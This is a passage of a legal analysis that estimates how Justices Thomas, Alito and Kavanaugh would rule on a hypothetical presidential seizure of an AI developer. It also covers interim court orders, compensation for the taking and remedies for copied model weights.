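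The conditions in § 3816 suggest that Congress did not want presidents to take companies whenever they saw fit, so for now the contextual clues favor the company. Suppose, though, that Congress had appropriated several billion dollars for the government to operate advanced AI data centers "by any means necessary to national defense." That law would not mention seizure, and Gorsuch would very likely find it too vague to authorize one. Barrett, however, might treat the appropriation as a clue that Congress meant to allow seizure.

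That is the kind of fact most likely to change her vote, and it needn't be a law about AI emergencies. Without such a fact, there is about a 90 percent chance that she would vote against the seizure. This is a little lower than for Roberts or Gorsuch, mainly because there is less evidence of how she would vote.

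## How would Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh vote?

Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh voted to uphold Trump's tariffs because they thought a statute authorized the tariffs. Kavanaugh's dissent, which the other two joined, noted that Trump had not claimed any power to act without Congress or against it. So they did not have to decide whether a president may take over a company without a statute authorizing it.

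Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh each have a long record of siding with the executive on national security, but in most of those cases Congress had given the president at least some authority to act.

### Thomas in wartime

Thomas set out his view of presidential war powers most fully in his dissent in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). Afghan allies of the United States had captured Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, in 2001, and the U.S. military was holding him in a navy jail without charge. Thomas was the only justice to accept the government's entire case.

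Justice Thomas believes the Founders gave the President primary responsibility for national security because one person can decide quickly and keep secrets. He quoted a 1948 opinion in which Justice Jackson called foreign policy decisions "delicate, complex" and full of "prophecy," and said judges were not equipped to make them. A claim that the United States will lose an AI race unless the government runs a particular company is almost entirely a prediction, so Thomas would probably accept the President's judgment.

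Thomas also wrote that when Congress has given a president broad security powers, courts should not infer that it meant to deny him others it did not list. A president could use that to argue that the existing seizure laws do not show that Congress denied him further seizure powers. But those laws are narrow and full of conditions, which makes them poor evidence that Congress wanted him to have more power.

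The steel case was awkward for Thomas in *Hamdi*, and he dealt with it in one sentence. Without saying the Court was wrong, he explained the result by quoting Jackson's point that Congress had already covered the seizure of private property with policies inconsistent with the steel seizure. To win Thomas's vote on the same reasoning, the President would have to show that Congress has since left the subject open, and § 3816, the 1948 law on military orders, would make that harder.

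Thomas wrote that the President "very well may have inherent authority" to detain enemy fighters, but he did not decide whether a president could do so alone, because Congress had authorized force after the September 11 attacks.

Thomas did the same two years later in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the military could not try Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, before a commission that broke rules Congress had set. Thomas was angry enough to read his dissent aloud for the first time in his 15 years on the Court. He wrote that the duty to defer to the President was "at its zenith" because he thought Congress had fully approved what the President was doing. In a footnote, he again left the question of inherent power undecided.

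The majority wrote in its own footnote, which Opinio Juris' *Case of the Month* (2006) reproduced, that even if a president can set up military commissions by himself, he may not disregard limits that Congress has validly placed on him. It added that the government "does not argue otherwise." The Bush administration readily claimed broad presidential power, but it did not claim this one even in a case about an alleged member of al-Qaeda. A president claiming he could disregard the limits in the seizure laws would be making a bolder argument about an American company.

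### What only a law can take away

Thomas is also one of the Court's strictest defenders of private property. He dissented in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), in which the Court let a city take people's homes for a private development. He complained that the Court protected people inside their homes but let the government take the homes themselves. In *Leonard v. Texas* (2017), police had kept $201,100 they found in a safe in a car. Thomas agreed that the Court should not hear the case, because the owner had not raised the right arguments in the lower courts, but he doubted that modern forfeiture laws give owners the process the Constitution requires.

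In his separate dissent in the tariff case, Thomas explains why he thinks property is special. He calls life, liberty and property core private rights, which the government may take away only under "the law of the land." He reads that phrase, from Magna Carta, to mean statutes and the common law, not rules made by the executive alone. His example is from 1611, when Chief Justice Coke declared that King James I could not ban new buildings in London by proclamation, because only Parliament could create an offense.

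Thomas has given an AI company's lawyers a very strong precedent. The order in the hypothetical takes property by proclamation, and Thomas thinks the Due Process Clause exists largely to prevent that.

Thomas distinguishes these rights from privileges, which the government may grant on its own terms. He considers importing goods a privilege, so he thinks Congress could let the President charge for it. He defers heavily to presidents on matters he classifies as foreign. He even suggested that an 1854 case gives them some power to impose import duties in peacetime without Congress, although Trump's lawyers had conceded that the President has no such power.

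Most of a domestic AI company falls on the other side of Thomas's line, because its buildings, servers and bank accounts are ordinary property in the United States. Its sales to customers abroad are foreign commerce, so he would let Congress authorize the President to restrict them, but the power to restrict those sales would not justify taking over the business.

The model weights are a harder case. Thomas thinks Congress can hand the executive its power to grant patents and copyrights, and he wrote the majority opinion in *Oil States Energy Services v. Greene's Energy Group* (2018), which treated a patent as a public franchise that an agency may reconsider without going to court. The government might argue that weights are also a public franchise. The company would answer that no agency granted it the weights. It made them and kept them secret, and courts have long treated trade secrets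 as property. Still, a president who copied the weights and left the buildings alone would probably have a better chance with Thomas than one who seized the whole company.

The two halves of Thomas's record are in tension. Hamdi had lost his liberty, which is also a core private right, yet Thomas thought the courts should leave the decision about him to the executive. Thomas could reconcile the two on the ground that Congress had authorized the war in which Hamdi was captured but has not authorized one with China. If he follows what he has written, he should vote for the company, and there is about a 65 percent chance that he would. The other 35 percent is the chance that he would treat control of advanced AI as part of defending the country, a job he thinks the Constitution gives mainly to the President "along with the necessary power."

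A statute would help the President win Thomas's vote, but IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law, would help less than § 3816. Thomas thinks Congress may not delegate the power to make rules about taking domestic property, even explicitly, so a broad reading of IEEPA could persuade him that the law is partly unconstitutional. In § 3816, Congress wrote the rule itself and left the President to determine whether the company had refused an order. Thomas defers almost completely to presidents on such findings. If the President had placed a formal order and the company had refused it, the chance that Thomas would vote for the company might fall to one in three. It would be about even if the President relied on IEEPA alone.

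### Alito under questioning

Alito's confirmation hearing began in January 2006, a few weeks after newspapers revealed that George W. Bush had ordered warrantless wiretaps. Senators repeatedly asked him about presidents who ignore statutes. According to CNN's transcript (2006), he called Jackson's framework very useful and said "Absolutely" when asked whether he agreed that war is not a blank check for the president. He also said that the Bill of Rights applies at all times and that the temptation to depart from it is greatest in a crisis.

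Alito also said that the president must obey the laws Congress passes, and that nobody can "override a statute that is constitutional." That wording leaves a president some room to argue that a statute is unconstitutional. When Senator Patrick Leahy pressed him on whether a president could authorize torture despite a law against it, Alito said he would need to know the specifics. He added that the branches often settle such disputes without the courts.

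Alito worried some readers when he mistakenly told Leahy that a president who defies Congress is in what Jackson called the "twilight zone." Jackson had used the phrase for cases where Congress is silent. The law professor John Q. Barrett noted in *Samuel Alito Misunderstands Justice Jackson's Famous Opinion in the Steel Seizure Case* (2006) that no senator corrected Alito.

Alito probably misspoke in his answer to Leahy. A few minutes earlier, he had described all three categories correctly to another senator, and even to Leahy he said that the president's power was at its lowest point. Barrett's more serious complaint was that nobody discussed how Jackson had applied the categories to the steel mills. The hearing shows that Alito accepts the test, but not whether he thinks Truman should have lost.

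### Alito and the scope of executive power

Tribe (2006), a constitutional scholar who testified at Alito's confirmation hearing, pointed to speeches in which Alito had supported unitary executive theory. In 1989 Alito praised Justice Scalia's dissent in *Morrison v. Olson*, the case about a prosecutor the President could not freely fire, and in 2000 he explained at greater length why he agreed with Scalia. When senators raised the theory, Alito told them that it concerns who controls executive power, not how much of it there is. That answer would be useful to an AI company, because a government lawyer who cited the 1989 speech in a seizure case would be applying the theory to a question Alito has said it does not cover.

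Senators also asked Alito about a memo he wrote in 1986 as a Justice Department lawyer. It suggested that a president's understanding of a bill he signs should matter as much as Congress's. A president planning a seizure could sign the next extension of the Defense Production Act with a statement that he reads it to allow takeovers. Alito told the committee that the memo was a rough first effort on an unexplored subject, so he is not committed to the idea. But few other justices would give such a statement any weight.

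Alito had been on the Court for five months when it decided *Hamdan*. He joined most of Thomas's dissent but not Part I, a general account of presidential power in war, which he found unnecessary to reach. He left it out from caution rather than disagreement. In his own dissent, he argued that the commissions were lawful courts because they had been set up under American law. Like Thomas, he thought Congress had given the President legal authority for them.

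Alito's later security opinions mostly favor the government. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men in California sued over the surveillance of their mosques. They argued that a 1978 surveillance law, which sets rules for how judges handle secret evidence, had replaced the government's privilege to withhold state secrets. Alito wrote for a unanimous Court that it had not, partly because the law never mentions the privilege. Government lawyers could apply that reasoning to the seizure laws, since none of them expressly bars a president from taking a company in some other way.

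An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the Court had recognized the state secrets privilege decades before 1978, but no court has recognized an inherent power to seize companies. Congress therefore had no such power to preserve or take away.

Alito also joined both of the main dissents in *Zivotofsky*, the Jerusalem passport case, which objected to a president's defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. Of his positions on presidential power, this is the most helpful to the company. But the president in that case was Obama, and Alito might be less willing to rule against a Republican.

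### Churches, homes and correlation

In domestic emergencies, Alito has been much harder on executives. In July 2020 the Court refused to block a Nevada rule that limited churches to 50 people but let casinos operate at half capacity. Alito dissented in *Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley v. Sisolak*, joined by Thomas and Kavanaugh, and wrote that a health emergency does not give officials "carte blanche" to disregard the Constitution for as long as it lasts. He accepted that officials need more leeway at the start, when they know little and have to move fast. A race with China has been going on for years, so the President could not easily ask for that leeway.

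In a speech later that year, Alito complained more generally about lawmaking by "executive fiat." Most of his examples were restrictions that conservatives disliked, and he may care more about worship than about who controls a company. But he objected to executives taking over the work of legislatures, and a president who seized a company without a statute would clearly be doing that.

Alito has also shown sympathy for owners. In 2006 he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that losing a home to the government is "still an enormous loss for people," even if they receive its market value. He mentioned memories attached to particular rooms, a concern that would not apply to a data center. His opinion in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) is more useful for a business. A Florida landowner wanted to build on wetlands, and officials told him to give up more of his land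 or pay for work on public property. Alito wrote that the government cannot demand money in exchange for a permit unless the demand is closely enough connected to the harm the project would do. The ruling might help an AI developer that lost a license after refusing to give the government shares. An outright seizure first raises the question of whether the President has the power at all.

In August 2026 Alito responded to critics who say he votes for whatever Trump wants by telling an interviewer that he always votes for the result he believes is right, according to Fortune's *Samuel Alito defends his court decisions* (2026). He said it was fine if that produced a high correlation with Trump's wishes or none at all. Any judge would say something like this, so it is very weak evidence. It does at least mean that he is not embarrassed by the correlation and feels no need to reduce it by occasionally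 voting against Trump.

Alito is the justice most likely to vote for the President. There is about a 60 percent chance that he would vote against the order in the hypothetical. That is slightly lower than for Thomas, because Alito has a less firm theory of what the government needs before it takes property. He pays close attention to facts and practical consequences, and the facts in this case would come mainly from the President. If the government presented credible evidence that China was about to make an irreversible gain, Alito might well look for a way to uphold a temporary version of the order.

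Alito deferred to Trump in the Chicago National Guard case, so any plausible statute would probably be enough to persuade him to side with the President. There might be only a 30 percent chance that he would side with the company if the President could rely on § 3816 after the company refused an order, or on the law about arms plants after announcing that war was imminent.

### Kavanaugh reads the steel case

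Kavanaugh has said more about the steel case than Thomas or Alito, and most of it favors the company. At his 2018 confirmation hearing, he named it as one of the four greatest moments in the Supreme Court's history. The others were *Marbury v. Madison*, which established judicial review, *Brown v. Board of Education* on school segregation, and the 1974 ruling that made Richard Nixon hand over his tapes. Nominees have good reason to praise cases in which judges stood up to presidents, so this praise alone is weak evidence of how he would vote.

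An article Kavanaugh had published the year before is better evidence. *Congress and the President in Wartime* (Kavanaugh 2017) is a favorable review of a history of war powers by David Barron, a federal judge whom Obama had appointed. Trump had put Kavanaugh on his list of possible nominees less than two weeks earlier, so praising Barron's book might have hurt his chances of nomination.

Barron argues that Congress can regulate how a president fights a war, including surveillance, detention and interrogation, and that presidents have nearly always complied. Kavanaugh called this argument "forceful" and said Barron's articles had been extraordinarily valuable to him as a judge. But he did not quite adopt the argument. Much of his review describes what "Barron says," and he noted that some people would disagree about the original meaning.

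Kavanaugh has written about the steel case that many people pay homage to Jackson's opinion but "fewer people really understand what it says." He thinks the hard part is deciding which category a case belongs in. No statute expressly prohibited Truman's seizure, but Jackson put it in the third category because a "phalanx of related statutes and failed congressional proposals" showed that Congress did not want it. Kavanaugh treated this as ordinary statutory interpretation, on which judges can reasonably differ. He recognizes that Congress can refuse a power by implication, but he has not said that he would find such a refusal in today's seizure laws.

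Kavanaugh could vote against the President even without finding that Congress had refused to authorize a seizure. He read Justice Black's majority opinion as a second-category ruling that the President has no authority when Congress is silent, "at least when taking action against U.S. citizens in the United States." An order against an AI company in San Francisco would fit that description. Kavanaugh also wrote that historical practice usually decides cases in the second category, and presidents have rarely taken over companies without a statute.

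In the review, Kavanaugh does accept that a president has an exclusive power, and even a duty, to repel attacks on the country and on American property. A White House might therefore describe a Chinese theft of model weights as an attack and the seizure as a defense against it. It would have to explain why defending the company required taking it over. Kavanaugh also listed directing troops and removing national security officials as exclusive powers, but neither is close to running a business.

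### Kavanaugh's wartime record

OnTheIssues' *Congressional authority needed for major foreign conflicts* says that Kavanaugh, as an appeals judge, generally left security matters to Congress and the executive instead of the courts. That is fair, but it treats Congress and the executive as if they agreed, and several of his opinions depended on whether they did.

In *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010), a Yemeni who had cooked for a Taliban-allied brigade challenged his detention at Guantánamo, arguing that the international laws of war limited the President's power to hold him. Kavanaugh wrote that courts should not enforce international rules against a president unless Congress or the executive had made them part of American law, but that courts should enforce the limits set by Congress and the Constitution. An AI company challenging a seizure would rely on those domestic limits.

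Two years later Kavanaugh applied such a limit. A new military commission had convicted Hamdan, the man from the 2006 case, of supporting terrorism. Kavanaugh's panel threw out the conviction because the law in force when Hamdan drove for bin Laden did not make supporting terrorism a war crime. Kavanaugh had worked in the Bush White House when the military first charged Hamdan, so the ruling is decent evidence that he will read a security statute against the executive when he thinks the text requires it.

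Kavanaugh would probably insist on deciding an AI company's case, even if the government argued that judges should stay out of the race with China. In 1998 Bill Clinton ordered a missile strike on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which he believed had links to bin Laden, and the owners later sued. Most of the appeals court dismissed the case as a political question that judges could not decide. Kavanaugh agreed that the owners should lose, but not for that reason. He argued in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010) that courts quietly favor the executive over Congress if they refuse to hear claims that a president has violated a statute.

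Both sides would quote Kavanaugh's opinion in *In re Aiken County* (2013). The Obama administration opposed a plan to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stopped reviewing it. A statute required the review, and the commission still had about $11 million from Congress to pay for it. Kavanaugh ordered the commission to resume, and wrote that a president may not disregard a statute because he dislikes the policy. But he added that a president with a constitutional objection to a statute may decline to follow it until a court finally rules against him. A president who thought the seizure laws intruded on his own powers could cite that sentence to justify keeping the company, but only until the Supreme Court ruled against him.

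### How far a statute would move Kavanaugh

Kavanaugh is much more likely to side with the President when there is a statute to interpret. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned fees that pay for phone and internet service in poor and rural areas, but he used a concurrence to explain how he reads security laws. He argued that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security or foreign policy. He wrote that Congress ordinarily wants the President to have "substantial authority and flexibility" to protect the country, and says so when it wants to restrict him.

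This is generous to presidents, but it is a theory about how judges should read laws, based on what Congress intends. It does not apply if no law covers the seizure, and Kavanaugh has never suggested that a president keeps this flexibility without such a law. In the tariff case he repeated that Congress can write a security statute narrowly and that courts enforce the limits when it does.

The President would also have to show that a law about domestic companies counts as a foreign policy statute. Kavanaugh said that the tariffs plainly belonged in that field and pointed out that they did not apply to goods made in America, but an AI model made in California is such a good. If he decided that the ordinary doctrine applied, he would look at whether earlier presidents had used the law the same way, and no president has used IEEPA to take over an American developer.

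Kavanaugh is about 80 percent likely to vote against the hypothetical order. He would be closer to the six justices who ruled against the tariffs than to Thomas and Alito. Like Roberts, he has voted to give the President control of the FTC but to keep Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve. The doubt comes mostly from his years in the Bush White House and how seriously he takes a president's account of a foreign threat.

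If the President had a plausible statute, Kavanaugh would be about as likely to vote for the seizure as against it. Section 3816 would be the President's best choice if he had placed a real order, the company had refused it, and the seizure went no further than filling it. IEEPA would be a weaker basis because it covers only property in which foreigners have an interest, and Kavanaugh would enforce that limit. Arguing inherent power would do little to win his vote.

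Kavanaugh might also be more willing to leave a seizure in place if the President asked for less time. In June 2021 he thought the federal ban on evictions was unlawful, but he cast the deciding vote to leave it in place because it was due to end within weeks and the time would help officials hand out rental aid. He warned that any extension would need a new law. The Biden administration issued a new ban without one, and in August he voted to end it.

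## Who would control the company while the case was pending, and what could the Court order?

A president who seized an AI company might need only a few weeks to copy its model weights, about as long as Justice Kavanaugh was willing to leave the eviction ban in place. The president's officials could run the company and copy the weights while judges considered its lawsuit. The government could then still have the copy after losing in the Supreme Court and returning the buildings.

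The early orders in the case could therefore matter more than the final ruling. Goldsmith (2025), in *Welcome to the Interim Docket Blog*, describes an interim order as one that decides whose position controls while a lawsuit is pending. Most of the interim orders in 1952 went against the steel companies.

### From seizure to decision in 1952

Truman announced the seizure in a broadcast on the night of 8 April. Within half an hour after he finished, lawyers for two steel companies had asked for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are for a few days until a judge can hear more. They took the request to a judge's house, according to Joshua Korman's primer on the case. That judge wouldn't act without hearing the government, and the next day another judge, Alexander Holtzoff, refused the order. Holtzoff was reluctant to nullify an act of the President and thought the threat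 of immediate harm was too remote. The same managers were still running the mills, with a separate set of account books and an American flag outside.

The case then went to Judge David Pine, who heard argument on 24 and 25 April. The government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, told him that only elections and impeachment limit a president's power in an emergency. Pine ruled for the companies on 29 April and signed an injunction the next day. He wrote in his opinion that a strike "with all its awful results" would do less harm than a court accepting unlimited executive power.

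The steelworkers walked out as soon as Pine ruled, which gave the government its best argument for a stay. The federal appeals court in Washington suspended the injunction by five votes to four on 30 April, the day he signed it. The majority relied on affidavits in which defense officials said the country needed the steel (Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues, 1952, *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co. et al. and Nine Other Cases*). They added that the companies might lose money, but the government had conceded that it would have to pay them back. The next day the companies asked the court to attach conditions to the stay, and it refused.

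Both sides went to the Supreme Court on 2 May. In its order of 3 May in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court took the case without waiting for the appeals court to rule on the merits. It kept the injunction suspended, but barred Commerce Secretary Sawyer from changing the workers' pay or conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. Justice Burton, joined by Justice Frankfurter, objected to the hurry.

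Truman had hoped that the threat of a pay rise under government control would push the companies to settle, so the condition removed much of his advantage in holding the mills. The two sides were close to a deal at the White House that day, but the companies stopped making concessions when the news arrived. The justices heard argument on 12 and 13 May, voted on 16 May and ruled on 2 June. Truman ordered Sawyer to return the mills at once. The government had held them for almost eight weeks, even though the companies won in both the trial court and the Supreme Court.

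### Nine months of tariffs

Trump kept his tariffs for much longer. A trade court ruled against them in May 2025, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them during the appeal. Learning Resources, which makes educational toys, had won a similar ruling from a different judge. On 17 June it asked the Supreme Court to take its case quickly, without waiting for the appeals court to rule.

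The Court's docket for *Learning Resources, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Donald J. Trump* (2025) shows that three days later the justices refused to speed up the case. They agreed to a fast schedule on 9 September, after the government asked for one. They ruled on 20 February 2026, nearly nine months after the trade court did. They found that Learning Resources had sued in the wrong court, and decided the legal question in a companion case.

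The Court can move faster than that. It decided TikTok's case in January 2025, about a month after the company asked it to step in. It would probably act about as quickly on the seizure of a leading AI developer. Even so, a month is a long time for the government to have access to a company's secrets.

### What officials could take

Officials would need employees' help to get past the company's encryption and access controls, but they could then copy a model's weights within hours. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

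The company might well give them that help. In 1952 the steel companies obeyed Sawyer's orders "under protest," as the Supreme Court put it, and sued. An AI developer that locked its systems or wiped its servers would risk criminal charges and would look much worse in court.

Weights alone lose value as newer models come out, so a president who wanted a lasting lead would also want the training code, the data and the results of unpublished experiments. Officials could collect the written material in days, but learning to use it takes longer and depends on people who can resign. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, expects that engineers could flee after a seizure. Their departure would frustrate the government, but it would also hurt the company, because a ruling in its favor two months later wouldn't bring them back.

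The wage condition from 1952 suggests a partial solution. A judge who wasn't ready to remove the Secretary could let his officials stay in the building but forbid them to copy or move the weights, open research files or dismiss anyone. The company should ask for such an order as a fallback in its first motion, because the order might protect very little after the first day or two.

### The route through the courts

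The company would sue the cabinet secretary who carried out the seizure. Truman's lawyers cited *Mississippi v. Johnson*, an 1867 case in which the Supreme Court refused to issue an order controlling the President's official acts. Pine replied that the companies had sued Sawyer, and that courts may stop an officer who acts without legal authority.

A developer based in San Francisco could sue there or in Washington, and would ask for a temporary restraining order the same day. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can extend it once for up to 14 more. Judge Holtzoff's reason for refusing a restraining order in 1952 would be weak here, because the worst harm could happen overnight.

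The judge would then decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case. If the judge granted one, the government would ask the appeals court, and then the Supreme Court, to stay it. Requests from Washington go first to Chief Justice Roberts and those from California to Justice Kagan, and either would almost surely refer this one to all nine justices. Either could first suspend the injunction for a few days while the Court read the papers. Lawyers consider these administrative stays routine, but one could put officials back in the data center for long enough to copy everything.

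For a full stay, *Nken v. Holder* (2009) tells judges to ask:

- how likely the government is to win its appeal
- whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
- how much a stay would injure the company
- where the public interest lies

The likelihood of winning and the harm to the government count most. The Supreme Court also considers whether it would probably agree to hear the case in the end.

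The company should do well on this test. In 1952 an injunction meant an immediate strike, but an AI developer that got its data centers back would go on building models. Officials would have to explain how the country would be harmed if the company's own managers ran it for two more months. Government lawyers would answer that blocking any presidential policy is an irreparable harm. They would quote a 2012 opinion in which Roberts said that a state suffers such harm whenever a court stops it from enforcing a statute, but the order in the hypothetical does not enforce one.

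The justices could also take the case before the appeals court ruled, as they did in 1952, and issue an order on who controls the company in the meantime. They did both in September 2025 in the case over Rebecca Slaughter's removal from the FTC.

### The government's record on urgent requests

The government has done very well on the interim docket, where the Court handles urgent requests while a case is pending. Trump's second administration had filed 41 applications by 28 September 2026, according to *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026). The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the George W. Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in sixteen years.

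| Count | Period | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Functions | 2025 | 21 of 24 decided applications granted, at least in part |
| Bloomberg Law | January 2025 to January 2026 | 21 of 27 orders favorable |
| Bannon | to March 2026 | favorable 80 percent of the time |

The 2025 figure comes from the orders in Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* used a somewhat different set of cases. Bannon (2026) complains in *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* that the Court often hid its reasoning.

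The government has kept winning since, though not every time. In August 2026 the Court let an executive order on voting take effect during an appeal, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (2026). On 29 September it again allowed deportations to countries the deportees did not come from. Vladeck (2026) was particularly annoyed in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* that the Court gave no explanation. But the Court refused to order California's mail ballots set aside, as Van Laar (2026) reported on 2 November in *Supreme Court Weighs in on DOJ Emergency Fight Over CA Mail Ballots*. A week later it let the government resume building a border wall near Big Bend National Park, according to Charles (2026) in *SCOTUS Handed Trump a Major Win on Border Security Yesterday*.

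These numbers overstate the government's chances in a seizure case. Its lawyers choose which defeats to take to the Supreme Court, and a SCOTUSblog contributor wondered whether they choose too cautiously. The counts also leave out requests that the justices put off. On 1 October 2025 they postponed a decision on the government's request to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve, which kept her in her job until they ruled for her in 2026. Most of the government's wins concerned immigrants or its own employees and grants, and none involved taking over an American business.

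Two interim orders from 2025 are closer to the question of model weights, and they suggest opposite outcomes. On 6 June the Court let the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, see personal records held by the Social Security Administration while a lawsuit over that access continued. The three Democratic appointees would have refused. Such a disclosure can't be undone, but the government already held those records, unlike a private company's model weights.

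*A.A.R.P. v. Trump* is more encouraging for a company. Lawyers for Venezuelans detained in Texas feared that the government was about to deport their clients under the Alien Enemies Act. In the early hours of 19 April the Court temporarily barred the government from removing them, and on 16 May it extended that protection. Justices Alito and Thomas dissented both times. So at least seven justices would act overnight to prevent harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. They could plausibly stop the government from copying a frontier model's weights for the same reason, although they may well worry less about a company's secrets than about a person in a foreign prison.

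### Two procedural obstacles

In *Trump v. CASA* (27 June 2025), the Court ruled six to three that federal judges probably have no power to block a policy for everyone in the country. Judges may give complete relief only to the people who sued. In the steel case, the companies lost control of their mills while they waited for a ruling on the law, for reasons unrelated to limits on injunctions. *Recalling Youngstown* (Radocha, 2025) nevertheless presents this loss as what would have happened if the Court had handled the case as it did *CASA*.

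*CASA* should make little difference to a single developer. An order that returns its data centers and protects its weights gives it complete relief without having to benefit anyone else. Pine's opinion of 29 April already treated each plaintiff separately. U.S. Steel had asked only for a freeze on employment terms, so he did not propose to give it the broader injunction he gave the others. If a president seized three developers, each should sue and ask for all the relief it wants.

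The Court's orders about money are more of a problem. On 4 April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, it voted five to four to suspend a restraining order that had kept education grants flowing. It reasoned that a claim to enforce a promise of payment probably belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the United States. On 21 August it applied that reasoning to $780 million in canceled medical research grants.

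Government lawyers would try to send the AI company to the Court of Federal Claims too, especially if it had federal contracts and they could describe the seizure as a contract dispute. That would be close to a complete victory for the President, because that court can award money but generally can't order officials out of a building. The company would answer that it wants its property back, not money. The August order helps the company here, because the justices left in place the part of the judge's ruling that struck down the agency's internal guidance.

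### Is payment enough?

These arguments rest on the claim that a judge needn't stop a seizure if the owner can be paid later. Roberts's opinion in *Knick* partly supports that claim. The five appeals judges accepted a version of it in 1952, and their ruling kept the mills in government hands for another month.

Owners generally can't get an injunction against a taking if they can sue for compensation afterward. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned trade secrets that a pesticide maker had given to a federal agency, the Supreme Court limited this rule to takings "duly authorized by law." The company would argue that the rule doesn't apply because no law authorized the seizure.

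Pine also quoted a 1910 ruling, *Hooe v. United States*, that when an officer takes private property without authority from Congress, the taking "is not the act of the Government." If the government didn't take the mills, it owed nothing for them. On that view, the argument from payment fails, because the owner can count on compensation only if the President had the disputed power.

In *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998), however, a federal appeals court held that an owner may claim compensation even for an unlawful taking if the official acted within the general scope of his duties. A secretary following a direct presidential order might qualify, so the government could fairly argue that an AI company today has a better chance of being paid than the steel companies had. But that doesn't explain why the company should have to wait for the money while somebody else runs its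 business.

### What is a $1.4 trillion company worth?

If the seizure were lawful, a court would have to set the compensation, which is normally the market value of what the owner lost. Porcaro cites a target of $1.4 trillion for Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. That is about a fifth of what the federal government spent in 2025.

A president would have good reason to look for a cheaper way to gain control. Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51 percent would give the government control for $102 million. Anthropic's structure could make control cheaper still. One special share will let a trust appoint most of the board, and another, held by a company for the founders, will carry 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share has a claim on the company's profits or assets. The government could take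 just those two shares, and Porcaro thinks it might owe far less than $1.4 trillion for them, though probably more than zero.

The other shareholders would say that the seizure had ruined their investment. Porcaro finds their case surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests. That seems too pessimistic, because investors who accepted that risk did not agree to let a cabinet secretary replace the trust. Porcaro also concedes that a court might be skeptical of the whole approach.

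The discount applies only to a president who takes the shares. The order in the hypothetical takes data centers and weights, which belong to the company and account for much of its value. The discount also would not help a president who lacks authority, since he has no more power to take two shares than to take a building. But a share seizure might be harder to stop in time, because the new directors could tell employees to hand over the weights, and the employees would be obeying their own board.

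A short seizure could cost the government very little. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had run a coal mine for several months during the Second World War, and the owner recovered a little over $2,200 for losses caused by a wage increase. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is a better precedent for an AI company. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the Court held that the owner could also recover for the customers it lost. An AI developer would claim for lost customers, departed staff and the lost secrecy of its weights. A court would find it very hard to value that lost secrecy if the government kept its copy to itself.

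### Getting the weights back

Pine's injunction, as quoted by the Supreme Court, barred Sawyer from "continuing the seizure and possession of the plants." The same wording would return an AI company's buildings but might not cover a copy of its model on a government server. The company would need an order requiring the government to delete every copy, disclose under oath who had received one, and stop using anything built with them. The last requirement matters because officials could train a second model on the first one's answers and then truthfully report that they had deleted the first. A judge could appoint a neutral expert to check compliance, though the government would resist giving the expert access to classified systems.

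All of this assumes that the government obeys the courts. Truman complied the same day the Court ruled. The record in 2025 and 2026 is more mixed, but open defiance of the Supreme Court has been rare. Cook remained in office while her case was pending. On 10 April 2025 the Court required officials to "facilitate" the release of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador, but they did not bring him back until June, to face criminal charges. Executive Functions reported that in June 2026 a Justice Department lawyer told appeals judges that courts could not halt construction of a White House ballroom even if it was unlawful. The judges seemed skeptical, and making that argument in court is much less serious than ignoring a ruling.

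Slow compliance would be the more likely problem for an AI company. If the government spent two months arguing about what "delete" means, it would have the model for that much longer. Almost nobody outside the government could tell whether a copied model was still running on a classified network, whereas everyone could see whether Cook was still at the Federal Reserve.

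## How likely is it that the 1952 limit would hold, and what facts would change the odds?

If the company's lawsuit reached a final ruling, the Supreme Court would very probably hold that the President had no power to seize the company. The chance is about 95 percent for the order in the hypothetical, which cites no statute and has no end date. It would fall to about 50 percent if American forces were fighting China and one of Congress's seizure laws plausibly covered the order.

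These figures are judgments, because the Court has only once decided whether a president may take over an industry without Congress. Research on predicting the Court, on wartime rulings and on presidents' success rates still helps show which guesses are reasonable.

### How well anyone predicts the Court

*The supreme court forecasting project*, by Ruger, Kim and colleagues, compared two sets of predictions for the Court's 2002 term, made before each case was heard. One set came from a statistical model that used only general facts about each case, such as its subject and the appeals court it came from, and the other from legal scholars and appellate lawyers who specialized in the field. The model predicted 75 percent of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59 percent, but the experts were slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes, getting just under 68 percent right.

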